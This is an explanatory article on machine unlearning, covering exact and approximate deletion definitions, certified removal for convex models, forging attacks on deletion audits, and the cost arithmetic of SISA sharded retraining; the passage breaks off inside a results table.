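# Machine unlearning: the cost of exact forgetting and the move from deleting examples to removing concepts

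## What it means for a trained model to forget

Machine unlearning is the problem of changing a trained machine-learning model to remove something it learned. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the name in 2015, according to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). Privacy law motivated most of the early work. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a company may already have trained a model on that data by the time someone asks. Researchers now also use the word for removing a whole subject or ability from a model, such as knowledge of a series of novels or of how to build a weapon, wherever in the training data the model picked it up. One of these jobs can succeed completely while the other fails.

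In *Making AI Forget You*, Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) reproduce an email that one of them received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people. The Biobank told researchers to stop using the data of some participants who had withdrawn. Deleting those people's rows from a spreadsheet takes a minute, but it doesn't change the thousands of classifiers that researchers have already trained on Biobank records.

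### From examples to parameters

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless.

Training repeats one small correction a great many times. The training program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted them. For a language model, the loss on a document is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the tokens actually in it, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. Calculus then gives the gradient, which tells the program how a slight change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and the program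 moves all the parameters a little way downhill. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the step in essentially this form:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/b) · Σᵢ ∇L(wₜ, xᵢ)

Here wₜ is the list of parameters after t steps, the xᵢ are the b examples in the batch, L is the loss, and η is a small number that sets the step size. GPT-2's training went through 40 gigabytes of web text about twelve times in this way.

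During training, the program uses each web page to adjust the model's parameters slightly, a handful of times. The trained model then runs on its parameters alone, so deleting the stored page changes neither the parameters nor the model's answers.

Subtracting the page's own updates would not remove its full effect, because the program computes each gradient at wₜ, which already reflects every earlier update. Had the page been missing from batch 1,000, the parameters would have been slightly different at batch 1,001, and from then on every *other* page would have moved them in a slightly different direction. Subtracting the page's updates leaves those later differences in place. To erase a contribution, one would first have to calculate it, as Choquette-Choo, Chandrasekaran and Papernot put it in *Teaching Machines to Unlearn*, and nobody has an efficient way to do that for deep networks.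 A database, by contrast, stores each record at an address. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) treats the mistaken comparison with a database as a main source of false expectations among policymakers.

Parameters stay fixed once training ends, while a *representation* depends on the input. It is the list of numbers, called activations, that the model computes internally for that input. Given "The capital of France is", a language model turns each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer turns these lists into new ones, until the last layer converts them into probabilities. Much of the work on removing concepts acts on representations, for instance by altering the lists so that a simple classifier can no longer tell from them whether a text is about a man or a woman.

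### The definition of exact forgetting

The full training data D is split into the *forget set* F, which contains the examples whose influence is to be removed, and the *retain set* R, which contains the rest. The *retrained reference* is a model trained from scratch on R alone. For example, if one of n patients withdraws from a medical study, F is that patient's record, R is the other n − 1 records, and the retrained reference is the model the researchers would have had if the patient had never signed up.

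Ginart and colleagues defined deletion for a single record, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the same idea for any forget set. Let Train(D) be the model that comes out of training on D, and let Delete be a procedure that takes this model and the forget set and returns a new model. Delete achieves exact forgetting if, for every D and every F,

Pr[ Delete(Train(D), F) ∈ S ] = Pr[ Train(R) ∈ S ]  for every set S of possible models.

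In words, the models that come out of deletion have the same probability distribution as the models that come out of retraining.

The definition compares distributions because training is random. The program randomly draws the starting parameters and shuffles the examples into batches, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters. Fixing the starting parameters, the order of the examples and every setting does not fully remove this variation, because operations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable, as Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues note in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025). Retraining can therefore produce many different models, so there is no single one to match.

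Deletion needs to produce the same distribution of models as retraining without the deleted data. Returning some model that retraining could have produced is not enough, because the choice of model can reveal what was deleted. Suppose retraining without Anna's medical record gives model A half the time and model B the other half. A deletion procedure could return A if Anna had the disease and B if she did not. Retraining could have produced either model, but anyone who knows the rule can infer Anna's diagnosis from the one returned. Requiring equal distributions rules this out because retraining never uses Anna's record, so the probabilities of A and B cannot depend on what it contained.

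Nobody can therefore establish forgetting by inspecting one finished model. Thudi and colleagues showed on standard models and datasets that a trainer can replace the batches containing a given record with others that produce nearly the same steps. The log of the run then omits the record, but the parameters are the same up to a small error. They compare this to asking whether someone who built a Lego castle from borrowed bricks may return a friend's brick by handing over an identical, unused one from another friend, leaving the castle alone. They conclude that forgetting makes sense only as a property of the procedure, and that a company claiming to have forgotten someone would have to open its procedure to an audit. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) stress in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that exact forgetting requires equal distributions, which spot checks on a finite list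 of prompts cannot establish.

Retraining any model from scratch on R trivially satisfies the definition. Ginart and colleagues conclude that the only difficulty is the amount of computation required, and that deletion is therefore different from privacy. A system that printed its entire dataset for anyone who asked could still support perfect deletion by no longer printing the deleted row.

Because retraining takes so much computation, many researchers accept *approximate deletion*, which changes the trained model so that it comes close to the retrained reference. A common definition allows two tolerances, ε and δ. For every set of models S, the probability that deletion produces a model in S may be at most e^ε times the probability that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with the two swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no set of models can be more than about 10.5 percent more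 likely under one procedure than the other. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a paper on the first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, notes that setting both tolerances to zero gives exact forgetting.

### A capital city and a phone number

Suppose a language model's training data includes an article stating that Paris is the capital of France. The publisher withdraws the article, so the model's owner deletes it and retrains the model from scratch. The new model still answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, because it learned the fact from thousands of other pages. It still "knows" the fact, which here means only that some prompt gets the model to produce it.

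A model retrained without the article can still name the capital, and exact deletion has still succeeded, because the retrained model is by definition the reference for success. A deletion procedure would be faulty if its models could no longer name the capital. Triantafillou and colleagues describe deletion as removing only the additional knowledge that the model had because it trained on the forget set. An article about a famous fact may add almost no such knowledge.

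*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) measures how much a model's ability to predict a document depends on having trained on it. A document's score is the difference between models' average accuracy on its text when it was in their training data and when it was not. To estimate these scores, the researchers trained 400 small language models per dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. A formulaic notice about new stock options, of a type with many near-copies in the data, scored 0.036, so training on it raised accuracy by under four percentage points. An unusual news item, typed in capitals, scored 0.65. The models went over their data sixty times, far more than is normal for large models, so the absolute figures are probably high, and the score reflects memory of wording more than of facts. The contrast between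 repeated and isolated text still carries over to large models.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) directly tested how deleting documents affects a model's knowledge of facts. They first counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer of a trivia question. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55 percent of those with about ten thousand. They then took 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every matching document from a large web corpus, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. On questions that originally had many matching documents, this model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus. The two models hardly differed on questions that had few, because neither knew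 the answers.

A broad enough deletion can remove common knowledge from a model, but this one took out about 30 percent of the corpus to target a few hundred questions. Much of that was unnecessary, since only a third of the 300 matches the researchers checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

The second aim, *concept removal*, is to produce a model that lacks the concept, here the fact about Paris, no matter which pages taught it. Triantafillou and colleagues propose naming the two aims separately and comparing concept removal to a model retrained without any example that expresses the concept. The aims coincide if the forget set contains all of those examples, but usually nobody can list them, and it is unclear where the list should stop. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has forgotten "Paris is the capital of France" must also avoid saying that the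 Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Deleting an article doesn't raise this question, because it is clear where the article begins and ends.

The reverse case is a private fact that appears in only one place. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated large amounts of text from GPT-2 and picked out 1,800 passages that it seemed likely to have memorized. More than 600 were verbatim training text. They included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, some of which occurred in just one training document. Deleting that document and retraining removes the knowledge too, because the model has no other source for it.

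Borkar and colleagues ran almost exactly this test. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained the finished model further) on encyclopedia text into which they had inserted email addresses, each occurring once. They gave the model 25,000 prompts, removed the addresses it revealed from the data, and fine-tuned the original model again. The removed addresses no longer appeared, but the new model revealed other people's addresses that the first had not. It took four rounds before the same prompts produced no new addresses. Chance does not explain this, since five control models fine-tuned without any removal revealed fewer addresses. Exact deletion worked in every round, but it guarantees a match with retraining, and retraining can expose the people whose data remains.

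Even for a rare fact, deleting every example that contains it may not change whether the model can produce it. The model may never have retained the fact. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models with made-up biographies and other texts inserted at chosen points. When the texts were inserted only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them, so deleting them would remove next to nothing. A model might also produce a fact it was never trained on. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model that has learned the general form of phone numbers might still produce a particular one after every document containing it has been removed. This is unlikely for any given number, but retraining does not rule it out.

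### Removal and suppression

A model can stop giving an answer without having forgotten it. *Removal* means that the parameters no longer carry the information. *Suppression* stops the model from showing knowledge that its parameters still hold, for example by training it to reply "I don't know" to questions about France or by filtering the word "Paris" out of its answers. Bogen and colleagues expect that suppression would probably not satisfy a law requiring the removal of training data.

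## Deleting single records from simple models, 2015 to 2022

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, obliges an organization to erase a person's data "without undue delay" when one of several grounds applies. According to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, these include unlawful processing, and withdrawn consent if the organization has no other lawful basis for using the data. The article doesn't mention trained models, and regulators only later considered whether it covers them. But it shaped the technical problem, because erasure requests arrive one person at a time, at any moment, and a company that retrained for days after each one would soon fall behind. Early research therefore looked for quick ways to delete a single record from a finished model.

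### Subtracting a record's share

Cao and Yang showed in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015) that deleting a single record is easy for models that depend on the training data only through sums.

A single record is easy to delete from a simple spam filter, because the filter only counts words. Suppose it has trained on 100 spam messages, 30 of which contain the word "prize". It estimates the probability that a spam message contains "prize" as 30/100. If the owner of one of those 30 messages asks for its deletion, the filter lowers both counts by one, and the estimate becomes 29/99, or about 0.293. The filter also has to correct its estimates for words that the message did not contain. If "free" appeared in 40 of the other messages, its estimate changes from 40/100 to 40/99. A filter trained from scratch on the remaining 99 messages would have the same estimates,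 so the deletion is exact. Deletion takes no longer for a filter trained on a billion messages than for one trained on a hundred.

The same method works for any learning algorithm that uses the data only through a few sums G₁, …, Gₘ, where Gₖ adds up some function gₖ over all the records. To delete record x, the program subtracts gₖ(x) from each Gₖ and recomputes the model from the new sums. Word counting and linear regression both fit this form. Cao and Yang tried the method on Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript whose training data an attacker might have polluted with fake samples. Subtraction took just under a second, compared with 26 hours for retraining.

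Many algorithms compute sums in rounds, with each round depending on the result of the previous one. Cao and Yang remove the record's share from the last round's sums and let the algorithm continue from there. After a deletion, a detector of malicious PDF files converged in 2.4 rounds on average, compared with 42 for retraining. They count a deletion as complete if the result matches any of the models that retraining could have produced. This is weaker than exact forgetting because the deleted record helped determine where the algorithm resumed, so it can still influence which of the possible models comes out. Algorithms that reach the same model from any starting point don't have this problem.

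### Clusters on a coarse grid

Ginart and colleagues showed that exact forgetting is also possible for an iterative algorithm, k-means clustering, which sorts records into k groups. The program picks k starting centers at random, assigns each record to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its records, and repeats. The model is the final list of centers. Deleting a record moves an average slightly. This may push a borderline record into another group and so change other averages in the next round.

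Their remedy is to round the centers to a randomly placed grid after every iteration. Suppose all coordinates lie between 0 and 1 and a group has 10,001 records. Removing one record shifts the group's average by at most 0.0001 in each coordinate. If the grid lines are 0.01 apart, the chance that this changes the rounded value is at most 1 percent per coordinate. The program keeps its intermediate results from training, so it can check whether the deletion would have changed any rounded center. If so, it retrains from scratch. If not, it returns the same centers as before, because retraining with the same random choices would have produced them again.

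Ginart and colleagues timed 1,000 deletions on each of six datasets. On a dataset of about a million records with 115 measurements each, the method was 584 times faster than retraining after each request. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, it was only 2.2 times faster. Each image has 784 pixels, so a deletion is likely to change at least one rounded coordinate. The rounding made the clusters between 1 and 16 percent worse by the algorithm's own measure of fit.

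"Making AI Forget You" (2019) also describes a method that splits the data at random into parts, clusters each part, and then clusters the resulting centers. Deleting a record requires recomputing only its part and the final merge, which was 13 to 71 times faster than retraining. SISA, a method from the same year, divides the data in a similar way for neural networks.

### Why subtraction fails for neural networks

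The gradient of a batch is a sum over its examples, so it might seem that a neural network also fits the recipe. Two steps of training on just two records, a and b, are enough to see the trouble. Write a(w) and b(w) for the gradients of their losses at parameters w, and η for the step size. Starting from w₀, the program computes

w₁ = w₀ − η·[a(w₀) + b(w₀)]

w₂ = w₁ − η·[a(w₁) + b(w₁)]

Subtracting both of a's updates from w₂ leaves w₀ − η·b(w₀) − η·b(w₁). Training on b alone would first have reached v₁ = w₀ − η·b(w₀), and then w₀ − η·b(w₀) − η·b(v₁). The results differ because the program computed b's second gradient at w₁ instead of v₁. To a first approximation, the difference is

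η² · H · a(w₀)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of b's loss, which gives the change in b's gradient as the parameters move. The deleted record is still there, in the way it bent the other record's update. If a takes part in each of T steps, every one of its gradients bends all the later ones, which makes about T²/2 such terms. For a thousand steps that is half a million, before counting the effects of effects.

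These terms can't be stored in advance as a few sums, because each depends on the parameter values at the time. As Thudi and colleagues describe it, the 2020 method Amnesiac Machine Learning records the updates from each batch and subtracts them on request, which leaves all these terms in place. The spam filter's parameters can be calculated from counts with a formula, but a deep network's parameters come only from running the random steps of training.

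Deleting a record is difficult only because the trained model depends on the path that training takes. If the loss has a single lowest point and training always reaches it, the path doesn't affect the final model, and the remaining problem is to calculate how far the lowest point moves when the record is removed.

### One Newton step

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, answered this for linear models such as logistic regression. These multiply each measurement in a record by a parameter and add up the results to get a score. With n records, the program minimizes

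L(w) = ℓ₁(w) + … + ℓₙ(w) + (λn/2)·‖w‖²

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on record i. The last term, called regularization, penalizes large parameters, and λ sets how strongly. Let w\* be the minimum. The gradient there is zero:

∇ℓ₁(w\*) + … + ∇ℓₙ(w\*) + λn·w\* = 0

Now remove record n. The loss on the retain set, L_R, lacks ℓₙ and has n − 1 in place of n in the last term. Its gradient at the old minimum is therefore whatever the missing pieces used to cancel:

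∇L_R(w\*) = −Δ, where Δ = ∇ℓₙ(w\*) + λ·w\*

The new minimum is the point where this gradient returns to zero. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L_R at w\*, called the Hessian. If the parameters move by a small step s, the gradient becomes approximately −Δ + H·s. Setting this to zero gives s = H⁻¹Δ, so the corrected model is

w⁻ = w\* + H⁻¹Δ

This is one step of Newton's method for finding a minimum. It can be checked on a one-parameter model that estimates an average, with loss ½(w − x)² per record and no regularization. For the records 1, 2, 3 and 10, the minimum is at w\* = 4. Deleting the 10 gives Δ = 4 − 10 = −6. Each of the three remaining records contributes 1 to the second derivative, so H = 3. The corrected parameter is 4 − 6/3 = 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3.

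The answer is exact because the second derivative of a squared loss is the same everywhere. In logistic regression it changes with w, so a small gradient remains after the step. Guo and colleagues bound this remainder. Regularization makes the Hessian at least λ(n − 1) in every direction, and Δ has length at most 2C if no single record's gradient is longer than C. The step is then no longer than 2C/(λ(n − 1)). The error of the approximation grows with the square of the step, multiplied by n − 1 and by a constant γ that limits how fast the second derivative can change. Altogether,

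remainder ≤ γ(n − 1) · [2C/(λ(n − 1))]² = 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

For logistic regression on records of length at most 1, C = 1 and γ = 1/4. With λ = 0.1 and 10,001 records, the remainder is at most 0.01. In practice the remainder was far smaller. Guo and colleagues also give a tighter bound that the program can compute from the data.

### Hiding the remainder with noise

Even a small trace of a deleted record can reveal that it was in the training data. For example, one parameter of a linear model might be nonzero only if the model was trained on a certain record. A correction that shrinks this parameter from 1 to 0.0001 brings the model very close to the retrained reference, but anyone who sees the 0.0001 knows that the record was there.

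Guo and colleagues therefore add noise when they first train the model. They draw a random vector b and minimize L(w) + b·w, which tilts the loss in a random direction. After the Newton step, the gradient of the tilted loss on the retain set is the small remainder u:

∇L_R(w⁻) + b = u

Moving u to the other side gives ∇L_R(w⁻) + (b − u) = 0, so w⁻ is exactly the model that retraining would have produced if the random tilt had been b − u. An observer who sees w⁻ cannot tell whether the owner drew b and corrected the model or drew b − u and retrained it. If the noise is much larger than u, the two draws are almost equally likely.

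The amount of noise sets the tolerances ε and δ of approximate deletion. If r is the largest possible remainder, Gaussian noise with standard deviation c·r/ε gives a guarantee with δ = 1.5·e^(−c²/2). For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so the standard deviation is about 4.4r. Leaving aside the small δ, ε = 1 means that an observer who initially thinks correction and retraining equally likely can never become more than 73 percent sure of either.

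Remainders add up over successive deletions. Once their total exceeds what the noise can hide, the owner has to retrain with fresh noise. More noise allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate. Guo and colleagues trained a linear scene classifier on a million photographs. Adding enough noise to lower its accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 percent allowed more than 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each deletion took about half a second, compared with two minutes to retrain. But the model is less accurate even if nobody ever asks for a deletion, and the guarantee is only relative to a retrained model that is also noisy.

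Differential privacy is a more drastic option. It adds enough noise during training to hide whether any given record was present, so the model needs no deletion step, but it usually loses far more accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, at ε of about 0.1, a fully private network was right 22.7 percent of the time. Guo and colleagues reached 71.2 percent by keeping only the lower layers private and using Newton steps for a linear layer on top.

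### Why the guarantee needs a convex loss

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, and regularization gives it a single lowest point. The derivation relies on this throughout. It starts from a zero gradient at w\*, the one point where training is sure to end. It then inverts H, which is safe only if the loss curves upward in every direction, and it uses a minimum curvature to keep the step short. The argument about noise also needs each tilt to lead to exactly one model.

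A neural network's loss has many valleys, and training without the deleted record might have ended in a different one. A Newton step at best finds the bottom of the current valley, and where the loss curves downward, it can even move toward a peak. The size of the Hessian is another obstacle, since it has one entry for every pair of parameters, or more than two billion billion entries for the largest GPT-2.

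Guo and colleagues avoid both problems by freezing a network trained on public data and deleting records only from a linear model on top of it. This works as long as nobody can withdraw the public data. The network in their photograph experiment was trained on a billion Instagram images, whose owners might later want them removed.

### Later bounds, and methods for neural networks

*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) examines how closely a model corrected by Newton steps matches a retrained one, using logistic regression with as many parameters as records. The distance between the two models shrinks as p^(−0.5) after one step and as p^(−1.5) after two, where p is the number of parameters. With a hundred times as many parameters and records, the distance is therefore ten times smaller after one step and a thousand times smaller after two.

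Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, asked what *any* method could achieve. Their setting is a loss that curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, as regularized linear models do. They measure excess error, meaning how much worse a model does on new data than the best model of its kind. If up to m of n records may leave and the model has d parameters, the lowest excess error that anyone can guarantee is roughly

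1/n + (m/n)² · e^(−2ε/(d+2))

The 1/n term is the usual error from learning from a limited sample. The (m/n)² term is the error added by deletion in the worst case, where the people who withdraw differ systematically from those who stay. With a million records (n) and ten thousand withdrawals (m), the deletion term is a hundred times larger than 1/n.

Retraining from scratch has ε = 0 and incurs the full (m/n)² loss in accuracy. For a model with 1,000 parameters, relaxing the guarantee to ε = 1 multiplies this loss by e^(−2/1002), or about 0.998. Approximate deletion is therefore almost no more accurate than retraining until ε is about as large as the number of parameters. At ε = 1,000, the guarantee allows an outcome to be e^1000 times more likely under deletion than under retraining, which is too weak to protect anyone.

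The case for approximate deletion has to rest on computing time, which the bound does not include. Regehr and colleagues' optimal algorithm retrains on the remaining data as one of its steps. They also find that the Newton correction has an additional error that grows with the fourth power of the number of deletions, so it suits a few requests much better than many.

Only a few unlearning methods for neural networks come with a proof. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) examines two of them. Model clipping continues training with noise in every step and pulls the parameters back whenever they leave a ball of fixed radius. Inside the ball, each noisy step makes it harder to tell where the parameters started, regardless of the shape of the loss surface. The method then trains on the retain set without noise to recover accuracy. Rewind-to-delete returns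 to a saved earlier state of the model, trains from there without the deleted records, and adds noise once at the end. Its proof covers only training in which every step uses the whole dataset, which is not how large networks are trained.

These proofs also use a looser definition than the one for linear models. It requires the result to be hard to distinguish from the output of some procedure that used only the retain set, but that procedure need not be ordinary retraining.

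### Why parameters alone cannot prove deletion

A certificate of this kind describes a procedure, and outsiders have to trust that the owner ran it. They can't verify this by inspecting the resulting parameters, because training batches that contain a record can be swapped for batches that don't and still produce nearly the same parameters. Thudi and colleagues demonstrated this swapping, which they call forging.

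A batch's gradient is the average of its records' gradients. Suppose single records' gradients typically lie a distance s from their overall mean. The chance that the average of b of them lies further than t from that mean is then at most s²/(b·t²). With s = 1, b = 1,000 and t = 0.1, this bound is 10 percent. Most large batches from the same source therefore push the parameters in nearly the same direction, so a replacement batch is easy to find.

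Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. To replace a batch, they drew random batches without the unwanted image and kept the one whose training step came closest to the original's. With 1,000 images per batch, the parameters after the step differed by about one part in a million. When they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error stayed below one part in ten thousand.

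This also undermines training logs as evidence. A training log lists every batch and every intermediate state of the model, so a verifier can recompute each step and check that it leads to the next state, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. Such logs were a promising defense against model thieves, who have only the finished model and would need to invent the whole history. But a company faking a deletion already has the true history and needs to alter only the steps that used the record.

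Thudi and colleagues conclude that approximate deletion is ill-defined, because an owner could leave the model unchanged and still meet the definition. The conclusion is sound for definitions that require only that the parameters be close to those of some model that retraining could produce. It is less clear for the (ε, δ) definition, which compares probabilities, because ordinary shuffling would almost never draw a forged sequence of batches, even if one exists. Thudi and colleagues anticipate this objection and note that an owner could change the rule for drawing batches to make forged sequences as likely as necessary. The (ε, δ) definition therefore still works if the training procedure is fixed in advance, but somebody has to check that the owner followed it.

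Other researchers doubt that forging would fool a careful verifier. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that batches forged with current methods are easy to detect because their gradients don't match the originals closely enough. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that a randomly drawn record will almost never reproduce a given update within a small tolerance, unless someone engineers the data to do so. These findings help an auditor who has the complete log and can recompute it precisely, but not one who has only the finished parameters.

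### What an audit can check

To let an auditor check the computation itself, Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computing, in which the owner supplies a cryptographic proof that a program ran as claimed on particular data. They add that this is not enough, because an owner could first search for forged batches and then give a valid proof of having trained on them. The audit also has to control where the batches come from. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a system of this kind that uses zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement to a verifier without revealing the underlying data, and includes defenses against two known forging methods.

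Another approach changes what deletion has to achieve. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) argues that definitions based on retraining are generally impossible to audit, because the auditor doesn't have the retrained model to compare with. It proposes testing whether a model's outputs are statistically independent of the deleted information. This independence, combined with a requirement that the model stay useful, implies a form of approximate deletion.

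An auditor who can run the owner's procedure repeatedly can also test its guarantee by experiment. Sarmasarkar and colleagues set aside a pool of candidate examples. In each run, they train on a random half of the pool together with the data outside the pool, then apply the deletion method to that half. The auditor guesses which candidates were used in training, based only on the resulting model's confidence on each one. If deletion were perfect, these guesses would do no better than chance. A higher success rate gives the auditor a lower bound on ε with 95 percent confidence.

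On a small image-recognition network, a Newton-type method with a proof for convex losses performed worst. Its ε was at least 142.5, so some outcome must be more than 10⁶¹ times as likely under one procedure as under the other. Continuing to train on the retained images, which carries no guarantee, gave an ε of 81.5, and model clipping gave about zero.

A low audit score doesn't prove that deletion worked. Model clipping scored about zero even when Sarmasarkar and colleagues set its ε guarantee to 100,000, a value too high to be meaningful. Either the method deletes far better than its proof shows, or the auditor's guesses are too crude to detect what remains of the deleted data. The measured and guaranteed values were much closer on simple convex problems, where the mathematics is easier to follow.

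The test also takes a lot of computation. For the methods without a valid proof, it took 50 runs to calibrate the guesses and another 10 to score them, each with its own training and deletion. An auditor would have to train a large language model dozens of times to check a deletion method that is meant to avoid retraining it.

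## Retraining in pieces: SISA and its arithmetic, 2019 to 2021

Retraining from scratch works for every kind of model, but most of the computation is spent on records that nobody asked to delete. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed organizing the original training so that deleting a record later requires repeating only part of it. They called the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It achieves exact forgetting in ordinary neural networks, whereas Guo and colleagues' certified removal needs a convex loss and noise.

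### How SISA trains a model

The program randomly assigns each of the N training records to one of S equal *shards*, then trains a separate network on each shard. The networks usually share one design, but they never exchange gradients or parameters, so a record can influence only the network trained on its own shard. Ordinary distributed training also splits the data among machines, but those machines share their updates, so every record can influence the whole model.

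Within each shard, the program divides the records into R *slices* and adds them one at a time. It trains a fresh network on slice 1 and saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. It then continues training that network on slices 1 and 2 together, saves another checkpoint, and repeats this until it has used all R slices. The checkpoint saved after slice 3 therefore doesn't depend on slice 4. Slicing suits any algorithm that can resume from a saved state when new data arrives, as gradient descent can. It doesn't help with decision trees, because new data can change the first split, which forces a rebuild of the tree.

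To classify a new input, the program runs it through all S networks and returns the label most of them predict. Bourtoule and colleagues also considered training an extra model to weight the votes. This model improved accuracy only modestly, and the owner would have to retrain it too whenever someone withdrew a record from its training data.

### One request, step by step

Choquette-Choo and colleagues illustrate the method with a million records in ten shards, each divided into five slices of 20,000. Suppose a user withdraws a record in slice 4 of shard 7. The owner deletes the record, along with the checkpoint after slice 4 and the finished network, since both were trained on it. Training resumes from the checkpoint after slice 3, which was saved before the record was used. It continues on the first four slices, which now hold 79,999 records, and then on all five, which hold 99,999. The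 new network replaces the old one in the vote, and the other nine stay as they are.

This is exact forgetting relative to a retrained SISA ensemble, not to one large network trained on all 999,999 remaining records. Records were assigned to shards at random, regardless of which would later be deleted, so a fresh run would be just as likely to produce the same split of the remaining records. If the ensemble is less accurate than a single network, exact forgetting does not correct that.

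Sharding alone reduces retraining from 999,999 records to 99,999. In general, if N records are split evenly into S shards, one deletion request requires retraining on N/S − 1 records, about S times fewer than full retraining.

How much retraining slicing avoids depends on which slice holds the deleted record. If each of the five steps makes the same number of passes over its data, the steps take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of computation, or 15 in total. Deleting a record from slice 1 repeats all 15 units, deleting from slice 4 repeats the last two steps, or 9 units, and deleting from slice 5 repeats only the last step, or 5 units. The average over the five slices is 11 units, or 73 percent of the shard's training.

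For R slices, a deletion from slice r skips the first r − 1 steps, which make up r(r − 1)/(R(R + 1)) of the total. The average of this over all positions is (R − 1)/(3R), so the expected share of the training to repeat is

1 − (R − 1)/(3R) = 2/3 + 1/(3R)

Even with slicing, a deletion repeats on average at least two-thirds of a shard's training, so slicing alone gives an expected speed-up of at most 1.5 times. A deletion always repeats the last steps, which take the longest because they go over nearly the whole shard. Bourtoule and colleagues found little further gain beyond about 20 slices.

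Slicing need not lengthen the original training. With R slices per shard, the program makes 2R/(R + 1) times as many passes as it would without slices, but most of them cover only part of the shard, so the total amount of training is the same. Dividing each of 20 shards into 50 slices produces 1,000 checkpoints, which take up about 100 gigabytes for an image network with 25 million parameters. At the cloud prices that Bourtoule and colleagues quote, storing them costs between two and six dollars a month, while the cheapest graphics processors rented for 25 cents an hour or more.

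### Why a batch spoils the saving

Now suppose the owner collects K requests and handles them together. Each one falls in a random shard. A given shard escapes one request with probability 1 − 1/S, and it escapes all K with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected share of shards that need retraining is 1 minus this. Multiplying by N and taking off the K deleted records gives the formula of Bourtoule and colleagues:

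expected records to retrain = N · [1 − (1 − 1/S)^K] − K

With 20 shards, and leaving out the final K because it is tiny, the formula gives these figures:

| Requests in the batch | Share of the data to retrain | Speed-up over full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 60 | 95% | 1.05 |

Ten requests affect eight of the 20 shards on average. Bourtoule and colleagues put the limit of sharding at about three requests per shard. The formula explains this limit, since at K = 3S the chance that a shard receives no requests is close to e⁻³, or 5 percent. The share to retrain depends on the number of requests and the number of shards, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so with 20 shards, twenty deletions require about the same share of retraining whether the dataset has a million records or a billion.

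The owner can also serve each request as it arrives. Each request then requires retraining on about N/S records, and K requests require about K·N/S, or slightly less because the shards shrink. With 20 shards, the first 20 requests take as much computation as one full retraining, and 60 take as much as three. This is still a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain the whole model after every request. But an owner who is allowed to wait could retrain the whole model once for all 60, which takes a third as much computation as serving them separately with SISA.

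K counts records, not people. If someone's 60 photographs were scattered at random over 20 shards, one request to delete them could require retraining on 95 percent of the data. Keeping each person's records in a single shard avoids this.

### What the experiments found

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each, deleting about 0.003 percent of each dataset in one batch. Purchase contains 250,000 shopping records, which a small network sorts into two classes. SVHN contains about 600,000 pictures of digits from house numbers. ImageNet has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and Mini-ImageNet is a subset with a tenth of the photographs and categories. The researchers measured retraining time by the number of records used in retraining, after checking on a graphics processor that training time grows in proportion to that number.

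The table compares their speed-ups with the combined prediction of the sharding and slicing formulas. If m deletion requests fall in the same shard, retraining restarts from the earliest affected slice. With many slices, the expected share of the shard's training that must be repeated is 1 − 2/((m + 1)(m + 2)), which is two-thirds for one request, five-sixths for two and nine-tenths for three.

| Dataset | Requests | Reported speed-up | Predicted speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
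|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 4 | 8.01 | 7.9 | 16.7 points |
| Purchase | 8 | 4.63 | 4.2 | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 18 | 2.45 | 2.2 | under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 | 1.4 | 19.45 points (top-5) |

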